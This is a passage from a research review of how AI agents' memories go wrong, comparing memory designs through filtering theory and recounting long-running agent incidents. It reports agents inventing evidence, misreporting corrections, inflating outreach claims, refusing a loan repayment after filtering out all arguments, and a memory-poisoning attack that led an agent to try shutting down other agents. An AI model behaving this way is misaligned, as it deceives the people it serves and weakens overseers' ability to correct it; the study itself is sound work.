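| WebShop, Llama 4 Scout | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
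| ScienceWorld, Llama 4 Scout | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 31B | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma, it lost to Reflexion on ALFWorld and to the memory with both episodes and lessons on ScienceWorld, by margins smaller than the variation between repetitions. Several of its wins were also narrow, such as its one-point lead on WebShop with Llama. Adding stored lessons to stored episodes lowered the success rate in seven of the nine rows, most sharply with Llama, the weakest model.

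A more direct test changed only whether the agent stored its guidance for later tasks. Storing it cut Llama's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on WebShop. Qwen's success rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. This is good evidence that storing guidance lowered success rates in these settings, but it doesn't show how, because stored guidance can mislead an agent both directly and through the episodes it shapes.

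Screening the lessons first didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson before storage, which raised the success rate of the lessons-only memory on WebShop from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when they added the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. This may be because a lesson can be right in general but fit the current task poorly, a problem that guidance written for that task avoids. Correct lessons did help in a test with 30 AppWorld tasks, where Qwen completed 23 percent without lessons, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones.

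Stored lessons also help when an agent meets the same task again. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that had learned from a mistake and stored the lesson got the task right again at the next encounter 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for an agent that only retried. Anti-Persistence gives up this kind of benefit, as its designers acknowledge, and works out its guidance again each time. It still used fewer model calls per task on average than the other three memories, partly because it often read the episodes directly and partly because some of its runs were shorter.

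In filter terms, Anti-Persistence resembles re-estimating from stored measurements, except that an agent's episodes depend on the guidance it was following at the time. Discarding that guidance later doesn't change what was recorded. If an agent skipped the exchange-rate service on Tuesday because of a warning, rereading Tuesday's record provides no evidence about whether the service was working.

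## Failures seen in agents running for days or weeks

In experiments, researchers know which notes are false because they planted them or have the right answers. When an agent works for weeks on an open-ended task, nobody has a list of the false notes, so observers have to reconstruct from logs where a false belief began and what it led to. Several such records exist from 2025 and 2026.

### Gemini 2.5 and the missing tea

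In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming a game of Pokémon Blue played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the software around the model as problems came up. The second took 406.5 hours without changes to the software.

The agent's recent actions stayed in its prompt, but every 100 turns a summary replaced them, and every 1,000 turns the agent compressed the summaries again. It also kept a primary, secondary and tertiary goal, plus extras such as contingency plans. Ordinary software maintained a map of the squares the agent had explored. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same prompt, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

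In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. At several points the agent decided it needed the tea, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for an especially bad form of this problem, in which false statements about the game enter many parts of the agent's memory, such as its goals and summaries. Correcting them can take a very long time, though Google doesn't report how long individual episodes lasted. Meanwhile, the agent pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. It also sometimes let its whole team faint, which sent it back to a healing centre and cost it half its money, instead of trying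 to leave on foot.

Long persistence doesn't prove divergence, though. A reasoner who starts out 95 percent sure that tea is in one of 20 equally likely places should still be 90 percent sure after searching ten of them without finding it. The agent's mistake was more in what it chose to test. Trying one drink from the vending machine would have settled the question, but an agent convinced that it needs tea has little reason to do that.

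The critic could do little about such errors because it received the same poisoned prompt and had the same training. Google lists the critic among the causes of the fixations. Its agreement added little evidence, like a second estimate with the same errors as the first. The map was safer from these errors because software filled it in from the game's data.

For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Google thinks this at least partly worked but may also have deprived the agent of some useful knowledge. The run took half as long as the first, but it also used a newer version of the model and finished software, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new prompt.

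### A year and a half of reported bugs

The longest record comes from the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies work towards assigned goals. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and they talk in a group chat. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes their memory. An agent gets its memory file at the start of each session, takes up to 40 actions, then decides what to add to the file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it. Within a session, agents often catch their own mistakes by checking the action log, but after enough summaries the file contains only the conclusion.

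Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the project in April 2025. It often misclicked and then blamed the platform. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that it once led the other agents through a week of debugging that "documented" 26 bugs. In December 2025 the project's director told the agents that most of these were user error. Gemini accepted this and recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". It later reported "game-breaking bugs" during a chess tournament and dropped out when the staff suggested workarounds.

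In 2026 a stronger version of the belief appeared. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, Gemini wrote a manifesto claiming "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". The staff asked for help from the other agents, who talked Gemini out of dismantling its firewall and told it to stop using outdated tools. Gemini then found that everything worked. The intervention took nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

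Its behaviour changed less. Gemini went back to working on the project's goals, but AI Village observes that "everything is now a bug" and that its work was no better than before. About 600 running hours later, in November 2026, Gemini reported that a new website's search function was "completely broken", then acknowledged that its test was flawed. That detail comes from AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Another model wrote the profile's narrative summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.

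In filter terms, the other agents reset Gemini's estimate but did not change its measurement model. Gemini still interpreted each misclick as a platform fault, so every working day supplied new evidence for its old conclusion. A thermometer that always reads half a degree high has the same effect. Editing the notes would not fix the problem, but recording where each click landed might.

Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw the Gemini models convince Claude models that the environment was broken, so the Claude models gave up on tasks they could do. Several agents then reported the same bugs, and the reports looked like independent evidence, as in Julier and Uhlmann's story of the tank battalion.

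In another episode, the agents invented a document, spent a day looking for it, and treated their own search as evidence that it existed. When humans told them it didn't, they took this as gaslighting. Kozobarich points out that their logs were evidence only that they had searched. Claude Opus 4.5 later described the episode in a history of the Village as the moment when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

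An agent can correct a false belief and still misrecord how it was corrected. Gemini 3 Pro doubted the director's explanation of the bugs and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them. When the bugs couldn't be reproduced, it wrote in its memory that it had debunked them itself, and left out the director. Its belief about the bugs was now right, but it had lost its best reason to listen to the director next time.

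### A loan and a line in memory

A case from August 2026 involves newer models and has a more exact timeline. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reconstructs that timeline from the Village's public recordings. Claude Opus 4.6's goal was to earn as much mana (play money) as it could on the prediction site Manifold Markets. It had borrowed 5,000 mana, which it had to repay on 7 August.

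| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 a.m. | Opus 4.6 considers selling its bets at a loss to repay the loan |
| 1:55 p.m. | Someone breaks into its account and takes most of its mana |
| 3:24 p.m. | GLM-5.2, the agent in charge of the others' well-being, warns of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 3:57 p.m. | Opus 4.6 changes "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
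| 7 August, 12:07 p.m. | It refuses to repay, even if someone gives it the full amount |

After the change, offers that would have let Opus 4.6 repay at no cost, or even at a profit, had no effect. The new line worked like a filter's gate, except that it rejected messages for their argument rather than their implausibility. The agent treated any argument for repaying the loan as more pressure. It did not change its mind in the period on record, and according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it even bet against its own repayment.

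floomf2653 believes that the theft, the warning and the memory edit led directly to the refusal. The order of events fits, but Opus 4.6 gave another reason when it refused, which was that paying would "gut my balance" and contradict its goal. It had the same goal on the morning of 6 August, when it still meant to repay, so the goal can't be the whole explanation either.

The episode also produced a false memory of a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 had been passing messages between Opus 4.6 and the site's users. It told a user, aydi, about a request that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 declined, and Opus 4.5 told two other users this but not aydi. The next morning, Opus 4.5 reread the chat with aydi and found a request that contradicted the story now in the agents' memories. It didn't remember sending the request and suspected that someone had impersonated it.

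The confusion began with a stale record, because the chat lacked the later refusal. A date on the message and a log of who sent it would have cleared it up. But GLM-5.2 accepted the impersonation explanation, and the agents' draft account listed the message as instance 66 of "Pattern 14", their name for this kind of manipulation. The count had been 58 the previous afternoon. Like the votes for ExpeL's rules, it grew with every new interpretation, whether or not the interpretation was correct.

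### Claims that grow, instructions that fade and entries from outside

Lam and colleagues sort memory failures by when they arise: poisoning when information enters memory, drift when the agent consolidates it, and conflicts when the agent retrieves it. Gemini's bugs fit this scheme awkwardly, since the memory accurately stored what the agent had misperceived. Other cases fit better and call for different remedies.

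AI Village agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, then made false claims about who used it. Drift seems to explain part of this. The charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as "social proof" to include in all future outreach. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries. Keeping the original email beside the note would have exposed the change. But the agents may not have believed the claim. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* quotes one agent's reasoning, which described invented user numbers as "traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, although it was unreliable about bugs.

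A forgotten instruction is almost the opposite of divergence, because the agent gives an earlier conclusion too little weight. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small office shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. The agent had a tool for keeping notes because the full history didn't fit in its prompt. An employee questioned the shop's 25 percent staff discount, since nearly all its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the agent had written the decision down. Marking old notes as less certain could help an agent stuck on a false belief, but it would make this kind of lapse more likely.

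Set procedures helped the shop. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts the enforced checks among its most effective changes, although it also switched to newer models. Agents in the Village reached a similar solution when GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks duplicate chat messages by requiring the sender to fill in a short form first, according to AI Digest.

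The shop's agent also stopped acting on a false belief after recording a false explanation for it. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, the company that restocked the shop, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but the agent returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended. Someone who looked only at the agent's behaviour would have thought the error was corrected, but the notes now contained a second falsehood.

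Stopping outsiders from planting entries in an agent's memory requires better control over who can write to it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to manipulate live agents. One agent, in a new channel without earlier context, accepted an impostor as its owner and let that person rename it, overwrite its files and reassign administrator rights. Another agent had written a shared document with a user, who later added malicious instructions to it. Those instructions led the agent to try to shut down other agents. Even an agent that weighs its evidence perfectly could fail this way if it can't tell who wrote the evidence.

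A program, as well as a person, can add false entries to an agent's memory. *My system denied having memories even though they were*, an operator's account, describes a logging program that recorded a refusal that never happened. The system treated the record as its own memory and added details. The operator corrected it the same afternoon.

### Frequency, causes and newer models

These cases show that the failure happens outside experiments and how it unfolds. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, because observers write about only the few actions that make an interesting story. By late November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken more than 358,000 actions on its computer in the Village.

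We also can't tell whether memory caused these failures, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without it. The belief in the tea came from training, so an agent without notes might have formed it repeatedly. The Village offers a rough comparison. Its agents share one memory design, but the elaborate stories about bugs began mostly with the two Gemini models, which suggests that the model is part of the cause.

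Controlled tests suggest that a stored error can override what a model is able to work out. In one case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent followed a false memory to the answer 122, though it later recognised on its own that the right answer was 61. Models differ a lot in how often false memories change their answers. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) planted false information in the memory of agents answering multiple-choice questions. The older Phi3-14b changed 34 percent of its answers on cybersecurity, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none on cybersecurity and under 1 percent on machine learning.

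The loan episode shows that agents built on 2026 models can still fail to doubt their own accounts of confusing events, which is harder than resisting a falsehood planted in a quiz. In the Village's record of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, helped correct it. GPT-6 Astra ordered it several times to stop unassigned work, and the project's leaders had Gemini 4 Argon review its code. Gemini 2.5 Pro promised "disciplined, silent inaction" after each order, but later acted on a command to publish that wasn't addressed to it.

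## Trials of uncertainty, forgetting and correction in agent memory

The agents in the AI Village kept plain-text notes, and people or other agents had to correct the notes that were wrong. Several research groups have tried to build correction into the memory itself, with mechanisms much like those engineers use in filters.

### Several explanations instead of one

BeliefMem, the memory system that Liao and colleagues propose, keeps competing explanations of the same events, each with its own probability. For the exchange-rate service, it could hold both "the service is dead" and "the service is busy". When a new observation supports an explanation, the software raises its probability *p* by a rule known as noisy-OR:

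new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Δ*)

*Δ* is the strength of the new evidence, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. New explanations start with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and no probability can go above 0.99.

BeliefMem's noisy-OR rule assumes that an explanation is false only if every piece of evidence for it was misleading, so it multiplies the chances that each piece was. If each observation has a strength of 0.7, the probability goes from 0.7 to 0.91 and then 0.973, and a fourth observation takes it to the cap. The multiplication is correct only for independent observations, and BeliefMem does nothing to prevent double counting when they are related. Three timeouts in a busy hour share a cause and provide little more evidence than one, but noisy-OR counts all three in full. The rule also ignores where an observation came from, so a sentence the agent wrote itself can count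 as much as a reply from the service.

If an observation supports a rival explanation, the software cuts the old one to 0.25, however many observations supported it. This prevents saturation, since even forty timeouts can't outweigh one successful call. But if a service failed now and then, the ranking would keep reversing. A success would cut "dead" to 0.25, and the next timeout would raise it to 0.775 and cut its rival. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memories for flipping back and forth like this, although BeliefMem keeps the losing explanation visible.

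BeliefMem doesn't change a stored probability as time passes, so in filter terms it has no process noise. The agent becomes less likely to retrieve an entry that hasn't been updated, but the entry "dead, 0.97" still has a probability of 0.97 a week later.

The main test with an acting agent used ALFWorld and the model Qwen3-Next-80B.

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| BeliefMem, most likely explanation only | 28.7% |
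| BeliefMem, all explanations but no probabilities | 51.8% |
| ReadAgent, the best competing system | 54.0% |
| BeliefMem, complete | 59.9% |

Showing the agent the alternatives added 23 points, and the probabilities added another 8. BeliefMem's lead over ReadAgent is less certain. Its 59.9 percent comes from a memory built from 1,500 examples, the best of six sizes that Liao and colleagues tried. With 2,000 examples, BeliefMem completed 53.3 percent of the tasks, slightly less than ReadAgent. With 274 test tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about three points.

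A bigger limitation is that Liao and colleagues built the memory in advance from expert demonstrations and left it unchanged during the test, so the result can't show whether probabilities stop an agent from reinforcing its own mistakes. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing this, they took 102 cases in which a badly wrong conclusion ranked high and the right one didn't appear among the retrieved entries. They then gave the memory ten updates, some valid and some misleading. BeliefMem moved the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions. But the experimenters supplied the observations, so the test didn't address the problem of avoided actions.

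Liao and colleagues also checked 211 conclusions drawn from long conversations, and found that the true one ended up with the highest probability in 87.7 percent of cases. This tests how well the probabilities rank conclusions. Testing calibration would mean collecting all the conclusions stored at 0.9 and checking whether about nine in ten are true. The researchers describe their figures as confidence scores, "not calibrated probabilities".

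### How much weight a model gives to stored evidence

A stored probability is useful only if the model that reads it gives it the right weight against new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured that weight in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model read about earlier tosses of a coin, either as a list of results or as a summary of the counts, and then saw sixteen new tosses. The researchers varied the share of heads in the old and new tosses to calculate how many new tosses carried the same weight as the old belief. An ideal reasoner would give 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones.

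| How the model received the 64 tosses | What they were worth |
|---|---|
| List of results | 20 to 53 new tosses |
| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 new tosses |
| Either, after a reasoning step wrote out the counts | 58 to 67 new tosses |

This comes close to measuring an agent's gain directly. Sixteen new tosses should make up about 20 percent of the updated estimate. They make up 64 percent if the agent treats its old belief as worth only 9 tosses, and about 10 percent if it treats it as worth 151. The largest models were no closer to the right weight than the smallest. Models of 8 to 12 billion parameters treated a summary as worth a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64, so adding the amount of evidence to a note wouldn't by itself make these models use it properly.

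The wording of the question also mattered. When a model had been told only the coin's rate of heads, no new evidence changed its answer to one question. On another question with the same correct answer, the model gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 tosses. Writing out the counts corrected the weighting, but the model's answer then followed the written count even when that count was wrong.

*BayesBench* (2026) gave models one toss per turn for a hundred turns. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger models often became overconfident and moved theirs towards 0 or 100 percent.

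### Fading evidence in the prompt

Language models may already have a form of fading memory. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested this by comparing models with a filter that weakens its belief before each new observation:

*p′*(*θ*) ∝ *p*(*θ*)^*γ*

Here *θ* is the unknown quantity, *p* is the old belief about it and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 1, the filter gives old and new evidence equal weight. For a bell-shaped belief, raising the curve to the power *γ* divides its variance by *γ*, which is equivalent to covariance inflation. The inflation factor of 1.1 used for the room thermometer corresponds to a *γ* of 0.91.

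Zhang and colleagues tested the basic and instruction-tuned versions of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B). Each model saw a hundred observations, and the source changed without warning after the fiftieth. In one task, a loaded die began to favor a different face. In the other, the average of a series of random numbers jumped from 2 to −2. Zhang's team then looked for the *γ* that best reproduced each model's predictions. The best value was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and instruction-tuned models discounted old evidence more heavily. The discounted filter matched the models fairly closely, and the remaining mismatch was typically under 13 percent of the total prediction error.

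Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had earlier found the same pattern with a coin that switched from 75 to 25 percent heads. Their version keeps separate counts of heads and tails, and multiplies both by *γ* before adding each new toss. With *γ* = 0.95, the two counts can never total more than 20 tosses, however long the record.

Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. If fading were the only reason the list lost weight, a discount factor between about 0.967 and 0.995 would make a list of 64 tosses worth 20 to 53. But a good fit doesn't prove that the models discount at a steady rate. A model that dropped the earlier evidence after detecting a change would also get a *γ* below 1, and all of Zhang and colleagues' sequences contained a change.

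For agents, the more important limit is that this fading applies only to observations listed one after another in the prompt. Once a model has condensed fifty of them into a sentence, no sequence is left to fade, and the weight the model gives that sentence depends on how it happens to treat summaries.

### Retiring outdated records

TEPA, a memory system from Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, removes outdated records from use instead of letting them fade. Each record has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim. The key might be "source of exchange rates" and the value "rates service". The software counts how often new evidence with the same key agrees with the value (*s*) or conflicts with it (*f*), and estimates the record's reliability as:

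(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

It retires a record if this figure falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent outcomes and less than 34 percent of them support the record. The agent no longer retrieves a retired record, but the record stays in an archive and can return if later evidence supports it.

TEPA responds quickly to conflicts mainly because of the second condition. With the first alone, a record with 40 agreements would survive 94 conflicts, much as the constant-state filter barely responds after a long run of readings. The second condition works like a short window, and two conflicts among the last three outcomes are enough to trigger it. Consistent with this, lengthening the window hurt TEPA more than any other settings change tested.

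Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In the third phase, the tools that had worked before stopped working and others took their place.

| Memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Keep only the latest success | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clear everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| Clear everything at the moment of change | 0.812 |
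| TEPA | 0.950 |

A success rate of 0.950 over 40 tasks means two failures on average, and most of TEPA's errors came in the first few tasks after a change. A second version of the test, which ran real tools on real files, gave nearly the same results.

After a reversal, keeping only the latest success did as badly as keeping everything. An agent that followed the old record failed, so it had no new success to replace that record. This is the problem of avoided actions again. The agent without memory did better because it had no outdated record leading it to avoid the tool that now worked.

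Retiring the old record can't explain all of TEPA's success. Clearing the memory at exactly the right moment was meant to show the best possible result, but it reached only 0.812. TEPA must also have adopted the replacement faster.

These tests used a scripted program instead of a language model, so they show how the update rule behaves when the agent always acts on its memory in the same way. They also gave TEPA keys that were all assigned correctly. When the experimenters scrambled 20 percent of the keys, success during the reversal fell to 0.777. An agent that files one timeout under "rates service" and the next under "network" would regularly make this kind of error.

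In a test with a real model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, TEPA scored 0.890 on questions about facts that had changed, while an append-only memory scored 0.583. Overwriting each fact with the latest version also scored 0.890, so TEPA's extra mechanisms made no difference when someone stated the new fact outright. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040 and the append-only memory 0.080. With a very long history, TEPA scored zero and the append-only memory 0.350.

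A separate test on changing user preferences used a version of TEPA that tries out a record before activating it. Retiring old preferences prevented harm in this test, but the overall score of 0.910 was statistically the same as with no memory.

TEPA acts only when it detects a conflict. If the exchange-rate agent had stored "saved file" as its source of rates, every report it finished using the file would count as another agreement with that memory.

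### Correcting a drone's course

A drone receives new camera images wherever it goes, so its memory has a regular supply of outside evidence. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Continuous Navigation via Memory-Augmented Kalman Filtering*, used this to correct a model that flies a simulated drone according to written instructions. Without correction, each small error in the predicted path carries over into the next prediction. Their system, NeuroKalman, goes through these steps:

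1. A small network predicts the drone's new state from its last state and movement, without looking at the camera. The state is a list of numbers that represents the drone's position and surroundings.
2. The system compares the current images with up to ten views stored earlier in the flight and retrieves the most similar ones.
3. A vision-language model combines the images, the retrieved views, the drone's coordinates and the instructions into a second version of the state, which serves as the measurement. It also gives a confidence score.
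4. Another network sets a gain for each number in the state, based on the innovation and the confidence score.
5. The system moves the predicted state towards the measurement by that gain. It stores the new view only if the confidence score is above 0.5.

On the TravelUAV benchmark, where success means stopping within 20 metres of the target, NeuroKalman completed 25.9 percent of flights in familiar scenes. A version of the benchmark's own model, fine-tuned on the same data, completed 17.6 percent. In new scenes, NeuroKalman completed 8.3 percent and the fine-tuned model 4.7 percent. The position error of the other models kept growing, especially after a hundred steps, while NeuroKalman's levelled off at about 30 to 40 metres. That is still more than the 20 metres allowed, which helps explain why most flights failed.

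Tang and colleagues also replaced the learned gain with fixed ones.

| Gain | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 24.1% |
| 0.9 | 18.1% |
| Learned | 25.9% |

A drone that relied mostly on its own prediction never reached its destination. But a constant gain of 0.5 did nearly as well as the learned one, so most of the improvement came from making a substantial correction at every step. Adjusting the correction to the level of uncertainty added less than two points. Running an ordinary Kalman filter over the basic model's planned waypoints also helped only a little, raising its success rate from 16.1 to 18.2 percent, because the filter smoothed the path without adding information about the drone's position.

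The retrieved views are the drone's own earlier observations, chosen using its own confidence scores, so the measurement isn't fully independent of the prediction. A Kalman filter would underestimate its error here. NeuroKalman doesn't calculate an error variance, and because it learns its gain from examples, training may partly compensate for this dependence. Lowering the confidence needed to store a view from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the success rate to 20.5 percent, which suggests that bad views in memory can do harm. Tang and colleagues didn't report whether the confidence scores match how often the measurements are right.

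### Training the memory update

In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a single summary after every action. The model writes each summary from the previous one, the last action and the new observation. They use the term "self-consistency bias" for the tendency of a false claim in one summary to survive into later ones.

In one example, an agent wrote in its summary that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed the agent in the kitchen with an empty pot. The agent corrected the location in its new summary but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, although it kept observing that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never recorded in the summary that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the corrected location became wrong again.

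The model fully accepted one fact and ignored another in the same update, whereas a filter with a low gain would have responded weakly to both observations. A single number for how readily the model revises its beliefs would therefore have been misleading. However, the researchers picked this run after seeing it, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

KEEPER adds four training goals for the model that writes the summaries. One teaches the model to predict whether the last action completed part of the task, and another to predict what comes next. A third makes its internal representation resemble that of a reference summary. The fourth, update stability, is the closest to filter theory. During training, the software changes a detail in the old summary, such as an object's location, and penalises the model if the change grows in its representation of the new summary.

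Price's condition for a bounded error requires an old error to shrink at each step. The KEEPER penalty applies only when a change grows, so a model could carry an error forward at full size without penalty.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on unfamiliar tasks, before any reinforcement learning.

| Extra training goal | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 92.5% |
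| Predict progress | 49.0 | 95.5% |
| Predict what comes next | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| Match a reference summary | 40.9 | 90.3% |
| Update stability | 48.6 | 94.8% |
| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% |

Predicting progress helped most and remained the best choice after reinforcement learning. The differences on ALFWorld are small. The three-point gain from predicting progress is four tasks out of 134. Stability training made no difference on the same unfamiliar tasks when Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5 2B.

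They didn't measure whether any of the goals made false claims disappear sooner. The model that wrote the summaries also chose the agent's actions, so the training could have improved its decisions without improving its summaries. A model could satisfy the stability goal by ignoring its old summary, which would remove true claims along with false ones.

### A variance inside the network

The designs described so far work on text or on an agent's overall state. *Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) instead puts the filter inside the language model. It starts from linear attention, a type of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size table of numbers. The table links keys to values, such as a person's name to the city where they live.

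Earlier networks of this type use the delta rule. For each new piece of text, the network compares the new value with the table's prediction for the same key and corrects a fraction of the difference. The network sets this fraction from the new text alone, so it makes the same correction whether the old association has appeared once or fifty times. Bui and colleagues describe the delta rule as a Kalman filter without the variance.

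Their networks track the variance too, so corrections to a link get smaller as observations of it accumulate, as with the thermometer. The networks also learn how much process noise to add, so old links can become uncertain again. If a text says several times that someone lives in Paris and then mentions Rome once, the mention of Rome can change the link only slightly, or by a lot if enough process noise has built up since the last mention of Paris.

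A full covariance matrix would be too slow, so Bui and colleagues tested two approximations. The diagonal version keeps a separate variance for each channel of the key, and the isotropic version keeps a single variance for each table. They compared both with KDA, a strong delta-rule network, at 1.3 billion parameters.

| Test | KDA | Isotropic | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 15.40 | 15.30 | 15.04 |
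| Average accuracy on six reasoning tests | 60.3% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Finding one of several similar facts in a short text | 47.4% | 41.6% | 62.2% |

The gains in ordinary language tasks were tiny. The large gain was in retrieving one fact from among similar ones, where protecting established links should matter most, and only the diagonal version showed it. Learning the noise values may contribute little, because fixing both kinds of noise at 1 in a smaller network lowered average accuracy only from 54.1 to 53.9 percent.

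Because the diagonal approximation dropped the correlations between channels, it unexpectedly overestimated the uncertainty of links already observed and kept overwriting them. The trained network corrected 94 percent of the difference on average. Bui and colleagues fixed this by counting each observation 128 times, once for each channel, when updating the variance, which lowered the average correction to 83 percent.

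The adjusted rule works for repeated keys but can make the network overconfident about others. Suppose two unrelated keys are spread evenly over the same channels, and the variance and noise are both 1. An observation of the first key should leave the variance of the second at 1, but the rule halves it. Chance correlations in a weather ensemble cause similar overconfidence.

The network also treats the noise in each piece of text as independent. If an agent's prompt contains the same mistaken note four times, the network may therefore treat each copy as new evidence and protect the mistake more strongly each time. Bui and colleagues report no comparison between the tracked variances and the actual errors of the stored links.

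### How the designs compare

| Design | Changing world | Double counting | Test of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | Reacts to contrary evidence, but beliefs don't age | Counts repeats as independent | None, only ranking |
| TEPA | Retires contradicted records | Counts repeats as agreement | None |
| NeuroKalman | Takes in new images at every step | Reuses its own stored views | None |
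| KEEPER | Rewrites its summary after every action | Aims to limit inherited errors, but without measuring them | None |
| Kalman Delta Networks | Adds process noise | Assumes independent noise | None |

TEPA has the clearest evidence for handling change, though mainly from scripted tests. Like any memory that forgets, it would lose useful evidence if the conflicts that triggered a retirement were only noise. NeuroKalman shows that regular outside measurements can stop an error from growing. An agent may not get measurements as regularly as a drone, which can't avoid seeing its surroundings, because the agent can go for weeks without calling a service.

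None of the five reliably separates new evidence from old conclusions. Anti-Persistence addresses that problem more directly by discarding its guidance after each task. Marking the source of each record is another option, but it helped only some of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Li and colleagues' coin experiment is the closest to a test of calibration, because it compares the strength of a belief with the amount of evidence for it. It suggests that an agent should write out a tally, such as "nine calls, nine failures", before drawing a conclusion. A model that did this would give the nine failures about the right weight for nine independent calls, even if the agent had made them all in the same busy hour.
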